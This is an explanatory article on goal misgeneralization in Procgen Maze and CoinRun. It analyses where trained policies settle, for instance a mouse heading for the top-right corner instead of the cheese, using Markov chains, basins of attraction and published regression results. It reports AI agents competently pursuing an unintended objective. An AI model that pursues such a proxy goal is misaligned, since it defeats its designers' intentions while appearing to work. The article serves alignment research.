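# Where misgeneralizing Procgen Maze and CoinRun policies end up, and why

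## The two games, the trained networks and what counts as settling

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained system stays competent in new conditions but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) reported what they describe as the first experimental demonstrations of it, two of them in simple video games. In Maze, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. The researchers trained a neural network to steer the mouse through mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner, then moved the cheese to random places. The mouse went past the cheese to the top-right corner. In CoinRun, a small figure runs and jumps through an obstacle course to reach a coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere along the course instead, the figure generally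 ran past it to the end.

Both networks kept their skills. The mouse still found its way through mazes it had never seen, and the runner still dodged obstacles. Langosco and colleagues use "failure of capability" for the more familiar kind of failure, in which a network gets stuck, dies or wanders about. They distinguish this from goal misgeneralization, in which the behaviour still looks purposeful but ends in the wrong place.

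If the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, a network that goes to the coin and a network that goes to the right-hand end behave alike and earn the same reward. Their behaviour differs only when somebody moves the coin. In the paper, the "intended objective" is the reward that the designers chose, and the "behavioral objective" is whatever the behaviour appears to pursue.

A network can also misgeneralize about objects rather than places. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a network to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, leaving out those where the red line blocked the way. But Maze with cheese and CoinRun with a coin make it easier to tell what such a network is doing, because the wrong destination is a location. One can check where the player ends up, from which starting points,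 and whether it stays.

### The rules of the games

Both games belong to Procgen, a suite of 16 games built at OpenAI to test whether networks learn a general skill or memorize particular levels (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*). A program generates each level from a random seed, so the supply of levels is nearly endless. A level here means one generated maze or course, with its walls, objects and textures fixed. Within a level the games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Any difference between two runs of one network through the same level therefore comes from the network's choice of actions.

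At every step the network receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and picks one of 15 actions. The suite uses the same 15 for all its games, and each game has some that do nothing. In Maze the mouse can move up, down, left or right. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examine how the maze networks trained by Langosco's group work. They count five actions: the four moves and standing still.

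Procgen generates Maze levels with Kruskal's algorithm. It starts with a grid of small rooms, each walled off from its neighbours, then goes through the inner walls in random order and opens a wall only if no route yet joins the rooms on either side. It stops when every room is reachable. Because it never opens a second route between two rooms, the finished maze has no loops, and exactly one path without backtracking joins any two squares. The paths from the start to the cheese and from the start to the top-right corner are therefore the same until they split at a single square, unless one destination lies on the way to the other.

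The mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares, with every size equally likely. Smaller mazes are padded to fill the same 25×25 grid. The image shows the whole maze, including the mouse and the cheese, so the network can choose each move from the current image alone. Touching the cheese gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode (one play-through of a level).

An episode of Maze also ends if the mouse has not found the cheese within 500 steps, according to *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022), which uses the same game for a different purpose. That is always enough time to take the direct path to any square, though in the biggest mazes the mouse may not have time for many wrong turns. The largest grid alternates rooms and walls, which gives 13 × 13 = 169 rooms. Joining them without loops takes 168 openings, making 337 free squares, so no direct path can be longer than 336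 steps.

CoinRun is a platform game in which the runner must get past stationary saws, enemies that pace back and forth, and chasms. Touching the coin gives the only reward, 10, and ends the episode. The generator varies the number and type of platform sections, the crates and the obstacles.

It is harder to analyze where a player settles in CoinRun than in Maze, because a single CoinRun image omits information that affects the outcome. The image follows the runner, showing only part of the course, and does not show the runner's speed. An older release painted the runner's velocity onto the image, and Cobbe and colleagues say that removing it made CoinRun significantly more difficult. Two moments can therefore look the same to the network but lead to different outcomes, for instance when the runner is at the same point of a jump but moving at different speeds.

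To measure the score available without real skill in the original benchmark, Cobbe and colleagues trained networks on blanked-out images. On CoinRun, such a network averages 5 out of 10. Each level gives a reward of either 10 or 0, so the network must reach the coin in about half of all levels without seeing anything. Because the coin's position is fixed, a habit of running and jumping to the right is enough to do this, and a network that can see needs only to avoid obstacles as well to get most of the remaining reward. In Maze, where the standard game puts the cheese in a random place, a network trained on blank images scores 4 out of 10 on the same difficulty setting, probably because the smallest mazes are easy to solve by wandering around.

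### What the researchers changed

In standard CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, next to a wall that closes the level (the end wall). Langosco and colleagues trained on these levels and changed the test, placing the coin at a random spot that the runner could reach. Standard Maze already places the cheese at random, so they changed the training instead, fixing the cheese in the top-right corner, and then tested on mazes with the cheese placed at random.

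CoinRun's original training levels were ambiguous enough to produce a runner that passes the coin, even though the benchmark was designed to make networks generalize well. The Maze result required a deliberate change to the training levels, following a suggestion the researcher Evan Hubinger made in 2020.

The website *Goal Misgeneralization* presents the same change to CoinRun, with videos of a runner that trained with the coin only at the end of the level and still heads there. The site describes the videos as cherry-picked, so they illustrate the behaviour well but don't show how often it happens.

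Langosco's group also trained maze networks with the cheese placed at random in a region around the top-right corner, and varied the size of that region. According to Mini and colleagues, there are 15 of these networks, one for each whole number *n* from 1 to 15. For network *n*, the cheese was on a random free square within the top-right *n*×*n* squares of each maze. The 1×1 network was therefore trained only with cheese in the corner. The 5×5 network, which Mini's group studied most closely, was also trained with cheese near the corner but not in it. A larger region makes the network more likely to go to the cheese in the test. Similarly, Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun networks on mixtures of ordinary levels and levels with the coin placed at random.

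### The networks and their training

A policy is the rule a trained network uses to turn the current image into a probability for each action. Langosco's group trained their policies with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. The network repeatedly plays for a while, and the algorithm then adjusts it so that actions that turned out better than expected become more probable. PPO limits how far each update can shift those probabilities. Training lasted 200 million steps of play across 100,000 generated levels, and each run took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

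PPO trains two outputs together, an actor (the policy) and a critic that estimates future reward. During training, PPO uses the critic's estimates to evaluate the actor's choices, but only the actor moves the player.

Both outputs use one shared convolutional network, which scans an image for local patterns and combines them layer by layer. The maze version has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million adjustable parameters. It has no memory, because the designers left out the part of the existing IMPALA architecture that carries information from one step to the next and did not feed in earlier images. The action probabilities therefore depend only on the current image, and the network keeps no record that the mouse has just walked into a dead end.

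Two training settings affect how a policy behaves once it has arrived somewhere. The first is the discount, which reduces a reward's value by 0.1% for every step it lies in the future, so cheese 100 steps away counts for about 90% as much as cheese within reach. This creates a mild pressure to hurry, and there is no other penalty for delay. The second is a small bonus for keeping the action probabilities spread out, which encourages exploration and discourages the policy from putting all its weight on a single action. When the trained policy's actions are drawn at random from those probabilities, the player will sometimes take a step that the policy rates as unlikely.

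The evidence suggests that the wrong destinations don't result from too little training or too few levels. Cobbe and colleagues found that networks overfit badly to small sets of levels, and that closing the gap between familiar and new levels could take as many as 10,000 levels. Langosco's group used 100,000. Their other settings were almost exactly the benchmark's defaults, and they report that the behaviour was consistent across training runs with different random seeds. More levels of the same kind would not have helped, because the coin would have been in the same place in all of them.

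### Where the players start

The mouse always starts in the bottom-left corner of the maze, and the runner always starts at the left-hand end of the course. Complete episodes therefore show where players end up from just one starting point per level, rather than from many. In the maze, that starting point is diagonally opposite the top-right corner.

The level changes between episodes. In one maze the mouse may have to go right along the bottom edge before it can climb, and in another it may have to double back several times. A policy that reaches the same corner through thousands of mazes handles many wall layouts, but it always starts from the same square.

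There is a second source of evidence for Maze. Mini and colleagues placed the mouse on every free square of a maze, fed each resulting image to the network and recorded the action probabilities. They drew the results as a vector field, a map with an arrow on each square showing the direction in which the policy tends to move. The image shows the whole maze, the policy has no memory and the game is deterministic, so these outputs are enough to work out where a mouse placed on any square would probably go. This method does not work for CoinRun, because a position on the course does not determine what happens next.

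The mouse can also actually be started elsewhere. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* describes resetting the mouse to every valid position in a maze and trying all four moves from each. The aim was to record moves for training other networks, not to study the corner.

Some caution is needed with the network's outputs for squares far from the start. A competent mouse that always starts at the bottom left has little reason to enter a side branch at the other edge of the maze, so the later stages of training would have included few images of it there. The network still gives an output for such an image, but training would have done little to correct it.

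### Optimizing systems, attractors and basins

In 2020 the researcher Alex Flint proposed a definition of an "optimizing system" based only on behaviour, so applying it requires no knowledge of intentions or internal workings. A system qualifies if it tends to move towards a small set of configurations, its target set, from anywhere within a much larger set, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. The definition applies to an object and its surroundings taken together. Critics dispute how useful the definition is for understanding agents.

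Mathematicians have older terms for much the same idea from the study of dynamical systems, which are systems whose present state determines how they change. An attractor is a state, or a small set of states, that the system enters and does not leave. Its basin is the set of all states from which the system ends up there.

A marble dropped into an egg tray rolls down and comes to rest at the bottom of one of the hollows. Each bottom is an attractor, and the sloping ground around it, up to the ridge, is its basin. The marble rolls back after a light tap, but a hard knock can send it over a ridge into the next hollow, where it stays just as firmly. Because the tray has many attractors, predicting where the marble will finish requires knowing which basin it landed in.

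In Maze, the level and the policy together determine how the mouse's position changes. When the cheese is moved away from the corner, the cheese and the corner are at least two candidate attractors, or places where the mouse might settle. The mouse stops at the cheese because touching it ends the episode. The empty corner has no such rule, so the mouse stays there only if the policy keeps choosing actions that do not take it away. The same is true of a CoinRun agent at the end wall with no coin beside it.

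Training gave the networks no practice at staying where the cheese or coin used to be. Every successful episode for the 1×1 network ended when the mouse reached the cheese, so the network never received an image of the mouse sitting in that corner without cheese. Langosco's CoinRun network was trained with the coin always at the wall, and likewise had no experience of standing there after the coin was gone. Evidence that a network reaches the old location is therefore not automatically evidence that it stays there.

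A policy that always takes its most probable action can remain in one place forever, but a policy that samples its actions from its output probabilities will eventually leave almost any place. If leaving typically takes much longer than an episode, the place is a metastable set, and an observer could hardly distinguish it from a true attractor over 500 steps.

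## A policy and a level as one dynamical system

In Maze, the probability that the mouse goes to a given square next depends only on the square it is on now, not on how it got there or how long it took. This is because the network has no memory and nothing in the image changes during an episode except the mouse's position.

Such a system is a Markov chain, which has a set of states and, for each state, fixed probabilities of what the next state will be. The states here are the maze's free squares, at most 337 of them. From any square the mouse can move to a neighbouring free square or stay put. It stays put when it does nothing or tries to walk into a wall, so the probability of staying is the sum of the probabilities of those actions.

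The chain depends on both the policy and the level, so the same network has a different chain in another maze, or in the same maze with the cheese moved. A researcher can write down the chain for one level from the kind of outputs Mini's group recorded for every free square. The results below are derived from the rules of the game and are not findings of Mini's or Langosco's group. The worked examples use made-up probabilities.

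Mini and colleagues use a similar description, writing the network's internal activations as a function of the wall layout, the cheese's square and the mouse's square. This omits the direction the mouse is facing. If the game flips the picture of the mouse when it turns from right to left, the same square can produce two different images, so the state has to include both the square and the direction. The result is still a Markov chain, with up to twice as many states, but some conclusions about a greedy policy become weaker.

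According to *Procgen Benchmark*, the documentation that accompanies the games' code, each of the 15 actions is a combination of buttons. In Maze, three combinations move the mouse left, three move it right, one moves it up, one moves it down and seven do nothing. The probability of a move is the sum of the probabilities of the combinations that produce it. If "up" has probability 0.3 and each of the three "left" combinations has 0.15, then "up" is the most probable combination, but "left" is the most probable move, at 0.45. "Greedy" here means taking the most probable of the five moves, counting standing still as one of them.

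### What the arrows in a vector field leave out

Mini and colleagues draw a vector field by giving each square an arrow. The arrow's horizontal part is the probability of moving right minus the probability of moving left, and its vertical part is the probability of moving up minus the probability of moving down. If the mouse goes right with probability 0.7 and left, up and down with probability 0.1 each, the arrow points right and has length 0.6. The arrow shows the mouse's average displacement in one step if no wall blocks any of the moves.

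The five action probabilities add up to one, so four of them are independent, but the arrow shows only two numbers. A square with no visible arrow may be one where the mouse almost always does nothing and has settled there. It may also be one where the mouse goes left half the time and right half the time, and so will leave on the next step.

The arrow can also point in a direction the greedy policy does not take. If the mouse goes up with probability 0.4, down with 0.35 and right with 0.25, a greedy mouse goes up. But the up and down probabilities nearly cancel, so the arrow points almost directly right. Tracing a greedy mouse's path therefore requires the probabilities, not just the arrows.

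Even a long arrow gives little information about unlikely moves. In a dead end where the mouse walks inward with probability 0.9 and outward with probability 0.1, the net arrow points inward with length 0.8. A mouse that walks inward with probability 0.81, stands still with probability 0.18 and walks outward with probability 0.01 has the same arrow but steps outward a tenth as often. Over a few squares, this difference has an enormous effect on how long the mouse stays in the dead end.

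### A greedy policy ends on one square or two

A greedy mouse makes the same move every time it is on a given square. Since the maze has a limited number of squares, the mouse must eventually revisit one, and from then on it repeats the same circuit. In a maze without loops, that circuit contains at most two squares.

To see why, suppose the mouse keeps moving around a circuit. Choose any square R on the circuit, and let X be the square on the circuit farthest from R, measured along the maze. Because only one path joins X to R, exactly one neighbour of X is closer to R, and the others are farther away. Call the closer one Y. No square on the circuit is farther from R than X, so the mouse must enter X from Y and return to Y when it leaves. The policy therefore sends it from Y to X and from X to Y, so the mouse alternates between those two squares. Otherwise, the mouse stays on one square because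 it does nothing, keeps walking into a wall or has reached the cheese.

A greedy mouse also settles within 336 steps, even in the largest maze, because it cannot visit any square twice before it settles. Episodes can last 500 steps, so a greedy mouse that has not reached the cheese by the end of one would not reach it with a longer limit.

Suppose a level has *k* attractors, counting the cheese as one. Every free square belongs to the basin of exactly one of them, because a greedy mouse can follow only one path from each square. Each basin is connected, because every square on the mouse's path to an attractor belongs to that attractor's basin.

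In a loop-free maze with *k* basins, *k* − 1 openings between neighbouring squares lead from one basin to another, and the greedy mouse never crosses them in either direction. A loop-free maze with *n* free squares has *n* − 1 openings in total. Each basin is itself a loop-free maze, so a basin with *m* squares has *m* − 1 openings inside it. Adding these up over all *k* basins gives *n* − *k* openings inside basins, which leaves *k* − 1 between them.

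If the cheese and the top-right corner are the only attractors, there is exactly one such opening. The mouse goes to the cheese from every square on one side of it and to the corner from every square on the other. A third attractor adds a second such opening. Ordinary play always starts at the bottom left, so the basin containing that square determines where the mouse ends up.

If the mouse's facing changes the image, a greedy policy can choose different actions on the same square. For example, a policy that continues in the direction the mouse is facing and turns round at the end of a corridor would make the mouse pace the whole corridor forever, crossing each middle square facing right on one pass and left on the next. A square could also belong to two basins, depending on which way the mouse was facing when it arrived. With up to 674 states instead of 337, the mouse would no longer be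 guaranteed to settle within 500 steps.

### A sampled policy eventually leaves every place except the cheese

The network converts its scores into probabilities with an exponential function, which never gives exactly zero, so a sampled policy has some chance of making any given move on any square. From any square, a path of at most 336 steps leads to the cheese, and the mouse has some chance, however small, of following it without a mistake. If it fails, it has another such chance from the square where it ends up. With unlimited time it has unlimited attempts, so it reaches the cheese with probability 1.

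This makes the cheese the only true attractor for a sampled policy. The corner can be at most metastable, and the important quantity there is how long the mouse takes to leave.

In a maze with no cheese, which Mini's group used for some of its tests, the mouse wanders forever. We can work out what share of its time it spends on each square by comparing neighbouring squares. Closing the opening between two neighbours would cut the maze in two, so the mouse must cross that opening equally often in both directions, give or take one crossing. If it is nine times as likely to step from the first square to the second as it is to step back, it must spend nine times as long on the second as on the first.

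We can compare any two squares in the maze by multiplying these ratios along a path between them. This gives a landscape like the egg tray, where the ground is lower in squares where the mouse spends more time, and the hollows are the metastable places. A maze with loops might not have such a landscape, because the mouse could tend to circle in one direction, and then it would not have to cross a given opening equally often in both directions.

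### How long a dead end holds the mouse

In the dead end from earlier, each step goes inward with probability 0.9 and outward with probability 0.1. On the innermost square, an inward step runs into the wall and leaves the mouse where it is, so the mouse takes 10 steps on average to move one square out.

Getting from the next square to the one beyond it takes much longer, because the mouse usually falls back first. Let $t_i$ be the average time to advance from the square *i* places out to the next one. Each attempt uses one step. With probability 0.9 the mouse goes back a square, and then it must recover that square and try again:

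$$t_i = 1 + 0.9\,(t_{i-1} + t_i), \qquad \text{so} \qquad t_i = 10 + 9\,t_{i-1}.$$

Starting from $t_0 = 10$, this gives 10, 100, 910, 8,200 and 73,810 steps. The total time to get several squares out is the sum of these.

| Squares out from the innermost square | Average number of steps | Chance of getting there within 500 steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 | almost 100% |
| 2 | 110 | 99% |
| 3 | 1,020 | 39% |
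| 4 | 9,220 | 5% |
| 5 | 83,030 | 0.6% |

Beyond the first few squares, each extra square makes the wait about nine times as long. *Procgen Benchmark* gives 15 steps per second as the expected speed for a human player. At that speed, a 500-step episode lasts about 33 seconds, but the mouse would take 68 seconds on average to get 3 squares out and about an hour and a half to get 5. It would be certain to get 10 squares out eventually, but that would take an average of 4.9 billion steps, or about ten years.

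The average of 1,020 steps for 3 squares is about twice the length of an episode, but the mouse still gets that far in 39% of episodes because escape times vary widely around their average, much like the waiting time for a rare event that is equally likely at every step. A place that holds the mouse for that long on average therefore looks like an attractor in most episodes but not all. For 5 squares, the mouse escapes in about one episode in 170.

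These times depend heavily on the probabilities. If the mouse goes inward with probability 0.7 and outward with 0.3, it takes 44 steps on average to get 3 squares out. With 0.99 and 0.01, it takes about a million. The policy with probabilities of 0.81 for going inward, 0.18 for standing still and 0.01 for going outward produced the same arrow as the original policy, but it takes 672,600 steps on average to get that far out, compared with 1,020 for the original. An arrow pointing into a dead end thus shows that the dead end tends to hold the mouse, but not for how long.

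A mouse in a metastable place can keep moving. In the 0.9 and 0.1 example, while the mouse remains deep in a long dead end, it spends about 89% of its time on the innermost square, 10% on the next and 1% on the others. A greedy mouse using the same probabilities stops on one square, but a sampled mouse repeatedly leaves that square and returns, so a test of whether it has settled must allow for these short excursions.

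### Which destination the mouse reaches first

If a sampled mouse always finds the cheese in the end, the probability of ever reaching it is the same from every square and says nothing about the policy. A more useful quantity is the hitting probability, the chance that the mouse reaches the cheese before the top-right corner. It is 1 at the cheese and 0 at the corner. Everywhere else, the hitting probability equals the average of its values on the squares where the mouse might be one step later, weighted by their probabilities:

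$$h(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s \to s')\,h(s').$$

Here $h(s)$ is the hitting probability from square $s$, and $P(s \to s')$ is the probability of going from $s$ to $s'$ in one step. Each square gives one such equation, and a computer can solve a system of a few hundred almost instantly.

A small T-shaped maze can be solved by hand. Its top row has five squares: the cheese, a square A, a junction J, a square B and the corner. The mouse starts on a square S directly below the junction. Suppose the policy behaves as follows:

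- At J the mouse goes left towards the cheese with probability 0.4, right towards the corner with 0.5, and back down to S with 0.1.
- At A it continues to the cheese with probability 0.9 and returns to J with 0.1.
- At B it continues to the corner with probability 0.6 and returns to J with 0.4.
- At S it goes up with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays there.

Going down to S only wastes time, since the mouse must come back through J, so $h(S) = h(J)$. At the other squares, $h(A) = 0.9 + 0.1\,h(J)$ and $h(B) = 0.4\,h(J)$. Putting these into the equation for the junction gives

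$$h(J) = 0.4\,h(A) + 0.5\,h(B) + 0.1\,h(J) = 0.36 + 0.34\,h(J),$$

so $h(J) = 0.36/0.66$, or about 0.55.

| Square | Where a greedy mouse goes | Chance that a sampled mouse reaches the cheese first |
|---|---|---:|
| A | cheese | 0.95 |
| J (junction) | corner | 0.55 |
| S (start) | corner | 0.55 |
| B | corner | 0.22 |

A greedy mouse starting from S always goes to the corner. A mouse that samples its actions from the same network outputs reaches the cheese before the corner slightly more than half the time. At the junction it prefers the right-hand branch, but it often turns back at B and chooses again, and it rarely turns back at A. A report that a network "goes to the corner" is therefore incomplete without the rule the player used to choose its actions.

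The example also shows why the decision square matters. In any maze where the paths to the cheese and the corner split, the starting square has the same hitting probability as the decision square, because the mouse must pass through the decision square to reach either destination. The mouse can only leave a side branch that contains neither destination where it entered, so the branch delays the mouse without changing which destination it reaches first. If the branch keeps the mouse until the episode ends, the mouse reaches neither.

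Mini and colleagues often measure a policy by the probability that its first move from the decision square is towards the cheese. In the T-shaped maze that probability is 0.4, below the hitting probability of 0.55. The two measures agree more closely when the mouse rarely turns back after choosing a branch and rarely returns towards the start.

If the mouse continues along a branch with probability 0.9 and turns back with probability 0.1 at each step, it will probably get from the first square to the cheese at the end before returning to the junction. The chance is 0.90 when the cheese is two steps from the junction and 0.89 when it is much farther away, because a mouse that gets past the first few steps is unlikely to drift all the way back. Distance alone therefore doesn't make the cheese much harder to reach, unless the mouse hits the step limit. If a mouse reaches distant cheese less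 often, the likely reason is that the network gives different probabilities when the cheese is far away.

Mini and colleagues also take the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path from the start to a given square, which makes long and short paths comparable. A path of 20 moves, each with probability 0.9, scores 0.9. The mouse has a 12% chance of following this path without deviating, but its chance of eventually reaching the square may be close to 100%. The measure describes how strongly the policy favours a route and ignores what happens after a wrong turn or after the mouse arrives.

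### What holds the mouse at the cheese and at the corner

A state that a Markov chain can never leave is called an absorbing state. The cheese is absorbing only because reaching it ends the episode. Even a policy that would walk past the cheese if the game continued stops there, so experiments with the ordinary game cannot show whether the mouse would have stayed. The step limit also ends episodes, but it can do so on any square, so it does not make any particular square an attractor.

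A policy can keep the mouse at the empty corner without the network having learned anything about staying. Walls block moves up and right from the top-right corner of the maze, so a policy that gives those moves high probability will keep the mouse there, as it would in any other dead end with walls in the same places. A policy that does nothing would also keep it there. The mouse's behavior looks the same in both cases, though it might differ if someone removed a wall.

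The share of episodes in which the mouse reaches the cheese is not the same as the hitting probability. Some mice reach the corner, then leave it and find the cheese before the episode ends, which raises the share, especially in small mazes, where the cheese is never far away. Others are still on their way to the cheese, or stuck in a side branch, when time runs out, which lowers it. To separate these cases, a researcher would have to record which destination the mouse reached first and how long it stayed there.

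### Why the same method is harder to apply to CoinRun

A policy playing CoinRun is also a Markov chain, but its state has to include the runner's speed as well as its position, and the position and direction of each pacing enemy that Cobbe and colleagues describe. Positions and speeds can vary in small amounts, and there are far too many possible combinations to list.

The policy and level can still be treated as one dynamical system when the image shows only part of the state, because a network without memory gives the same action probabilities in any two states that produce the same image. However, a researcher cannot work out the runner's future from the image alone. *Procgen Benchmark* describes a setting that paints the player's velocity in the top-left corner of the image in certain games, but this setting is off by default.

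The results for greedy policies also don't hold in CoinRun, because they depend on a maze without loops and on a world in which only the mouse moves. Even if the runner stands still, a pacing enemy takes the game through a long cycle of states. The basins need not be connected regions of the course, either. From the same spot, a runner might clear a chasm at one speed and fall in at a slightly lower one.

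Death ends the episode, so it is an absorbing state, just like touching the coin. Even with unlimited time, a runner that samples its actions is therefore not certain to reach the coin, because it may die first. It may also drop from a ledge that is too high to jump back onto, which puts a coin behind it permanently out of reach. Langosco and colleagues count both dying and getting stuck as failures of capability, but only death is final by the rules of the game. A stuck runner might still free itself with an unlikely sequence of moves.

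A researcher could still estimate where the runner will end up, because the games' code can save and restore a game's complete state. They could save a state partway through a course, restart from it many times while sampling the policy's actions, and count how many runs end at the coin, in death or somewhere else. A hundred runs would usually give each probability to within about ten percentage points. A greedy policy would need only one run from each saved state, because neither the game nor the policy would involve chance.

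## Where the maze mouse settles, and what decides it

The maze networks trained with cheese in the smallest regions, 1×1 and 2×2, behave most simply. Mini and colleagues report that these two networks did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares, so they left both out of their statistics on how the mouse chooses between the cheese and the corner.

A mouse that ignores the cheese will still sometimes run into it, and touching it ends the episode. Suppose a greedy mouse always takes the direct path to the corner. If the cheese lies partway along a corridor, it cuts the maze in two, and a mouse that starts in the part without the corner has to cross the cheese's square, so that whole part belongs to the cheese's basin. If the cheese lies at the end of a dead end, its basin is only its own square. The cheese therefore has a basin in every maze, whatever the network. A network responds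 to cheese if the basin also includes squares from which the mouse could have reached the corner without touching the cheese.

The 5×5 network does respond to cheese in this sense, even when the cheese is far from the region where it lay in training.

### The resting places of the 5×5 network

The 5×5 mouse settles at the cheese, in the top-right region, or somewhere else. In the maze generated from seed 0, for example, the cheese is on the left, and a mouse that does not go to it moves to the right-hand side and stops far below the top-right 5×5 squares. Mini and colleagues note that in some mazes the mouse goes to neither the cheese nor the corner, and they show one where it settles towards the bottom right.

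The researchers at first dismissed seed 0 as an exception. They had expected one pull towards the cheese and one towards the corner, and changed their minds only after finding the same thing in several other mazes. Langosco and colleagues mention that a maze network with different training, which was meant to reach a yellow line, also occasionally got stuck in a corner.

The mouse may stop in these places because the network favours moves up and to the right, even where the route to the corner first goes left or down. A dead end with walls above and to the right would then hold the mouse as the real corner does. This is a guess, and testing it would require comparing the walls around many stopping places.

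### Where the boundaries lie in four mazes

In a maze with exactly two attractors, the one opening that a greedy mouse never crosses must lie on the path between them, because otherwise both attractors would be on the same side of it. Every other square connects to that path at a single point, so where the mouse ends up depends only on which side of the opening that point is on. For the usual starting square, that point is the decision square. The mouse ends at the cheese if the opening is between the decision square and the corner, and at the corner if the opening is between the decision square and the cheese.

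The published vector fields show roughly where this boundary is. The researchers chose mazes that were interesting and small enough to read, so these examples show what can happen but not how often.

| Seed | Where the mouse goes when it is not near the cheese | Where the boundary lies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The right-hand side, far below the corner | Between the cheese on the left and the stopping place on the right |
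| 59,195 | The top-right corner | Less than three squares north of the cheese |
| 89,327 | The top centre | A short distance from the cheese |
| 89,109 | The top centre | Right beside the cheese |

In seed 59,195, a mouse three squares north of the cheese leaves for the corner, so the cheese's basin extends at most two squares in that direction. In seed 89,109 the basin is even smaller, and only a mouse right next to the cheese goes to it. The same network would appear to ignore cheese if the mouse started almost anywhere else in that maze.

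The cheese's basin can also be large. In seed 26,307 the arrows lead to cheese at the bottom centre, and in seed 95,942 they lead to cheese in the bottom-right corner. The basin's size therefore varies greatly between mazes, even though the network is the same.

In seeds 89,327 and 89,109 the arrows lead to the top centre instead of the top right, so these mazes may contain more unplanned stopping places. The arrows alone can't show whether a mouse would stay at the top centre for the rest of the episode or only pause there before continuing. The boundaries in the table could also be a square or so away from where a greedy mouse would change direction.

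Nobody appears to have published a count of attractors across a large sample of mazes. Researchers who have watched the 5×5 mouse stop in unexpected places variously describe this as happening in several mazes and as very rare. Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from 100 mazes and measured how strongly the unedited network favours the direct path to each square. This measure does not show where the mouse stays, but it was highest for squares near the path from the bottom-left corner to the top-right corner.

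Counting the attractors of the greedy policy would take little compute. A researcher would place the mouse on every free square, record the most probable move and follow the moves until they repeat. This would take at most 337 images per maze, or twice that if the direction the mouse faces changes the picture. For 5,000 mazes, that is about 1.7 million images, less than 1% of the number the network processed in training.

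### The 5×5 mouse usually gets the cheese

The 5×5 network reaches the cheese in most mazes, including most of those where it has to turn away from the corner to reach it. The usual summary of the Maze experiment, that the mouse ignores the cheese and goes to the corner, describes the 1×1 network well but not the 5×5 network.

For each of the 15 networks, Mini and colleagues picked 10,000 random maze seeds and ran the sampled policy for one episode on each. They discarded mazes without a decision square, because the mouse does not have to choose in those mazes. They also discarded mazes with cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares, to test behaviour outside the training conditions. This left 5,239 episodes for the 5×5 network, and the mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

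An earlier analysis by the same group, also from 2023, gave a similar figure, 69.1%, in mazes with a decision square. Success should be easy in the mazes that the later analysis discarded. If the mouse reached the cheese in all of them, its overall success rate would be about 85%.

The 71.4% success rate may include mazes with cheese in the training region. An earlier description of the same 5,239 episodes mentions discarding mazes without decision squares, but not mazes with cheese in that region. The network almost always succeeds when the cheese is there, so if those mazes remained in the sample, the success rate for cheese elsewhere would be lower than 71.4%.

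In some of the other 28.6% of episodes, the mouse may have stopped somewhere other than the corner or still been wandering when time ran out.

### Which features of a maze predict the outcome

The group used logistic regression to find out what distinguishes the mazes where the mouse gets the cheese. This method multiplies each feature of a maze by a coefficient, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability that the mouse gets the cheese. A negative coefficient on a distance means that the mouse is less likely to get the cheese when that distance is larger and the other features in the regression stay the same. They also used a penalty that shrinks coefficients and sets those of unhelpful features to zero.

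The first analysis fitted the regression to 8,000 mazes and tested it on 2,000 others. Using four distances, the regression predicted the outcome correctly in 83.3% of the test mazes. Always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese would have been correct in 69.1%.

For the later analysis, Mini and colleagues considered 11 features. Ten were distances between pairs of landmarks: the cheese, the decision square, the top-right square and the top-right 5×5 region. They measured each distance in a straight line and in steps through the maze. The eleventh was the cheese's distance from the bottom-left corner of the full 25×25 grid.

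Used alone, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right region gave an accuracy of 77.5%, and the distance from the cheese to the top-right square gave 77.3%. The distance from the cheese to the decision square gave 76.1% when measured in a straight line and 75.4% when measured along the path. All four distances between the decision square and the corner did slightly worse than always guessing "cheese", as did the eleventh feature. So knowing how far the mouse is from the corner when it chooses doesn't help predict its choice unless one also knows something about the cheese.

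Mini and colleagues then settled on three features, which together gave an accuracy of 82.4%. That is about 38% fewer errors than always guessing "cheese". They fitted the regression ten times, each time holding back a different random 20% of the mazes for testing.

| Feature | Coefficient in the first analysis | Coefficient in the later analysis | Later accuracy without this feature |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
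| Straight-line distance from cheese to top-right square | −2.786 | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Path distance from decision square to cheese | −1.084 | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | −0.623 | −0.516 | 81.7% |
| Straight-line distance from decision square to top-right 5×5 region | +1.326 | Not used | Not used |

The researchers must have rescaled the distances, probably so that one unit is one standard deviation, a common measure of how much a quantity varies. If the coefficient of −1.405 were per square, the mouse would almost never reach cheese ten squares from the corner, which is hard to reconcile with the network's success in most mazes. If the units are standard deviations, the later regression gives an 80% chance of reaching the cheese in a maze where all three distances are average. Moving the cheese one standard deviation farther from the corner,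 without changing the other distances, lowers this to 49%. Mini and colleagues warn against relying on the sizes of the coefficients and put more weight on their signs.

The distance from the cheese to the corner is the strongest predictor. Leaving it out lowers accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, while leaving out either of the others lowers it by less than one point. Two hand-picked mazes show the same effect. In one, the mouse goes four squares out of its way to collect cheese on the right-hand side. In the other, it ignores cheese two squares from its starting square and heads for the top right. The ignored cheese is closer to the mouse by either measure of distance, but much farther from the corner.

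### Why straight-line distance should not matter to an optimal player

The network might resemble a player that values both the corner and the cheese, and values each less the longer it takes to reach. A player that maximized its reward would go to the cheese in every maze, regardless of these distances, because nothing else earns reward.

Suppose such a player values the cheese at $C$ and the corner at $K$. From the decision square, the cheese is $d_C$ steps away and the corner is $d_K$ steps away. With the training discount of 0.1% per step, it should choose the cheese when

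$$0.999^{d_C}\,C > 0.999^{d_K}\,K.$$

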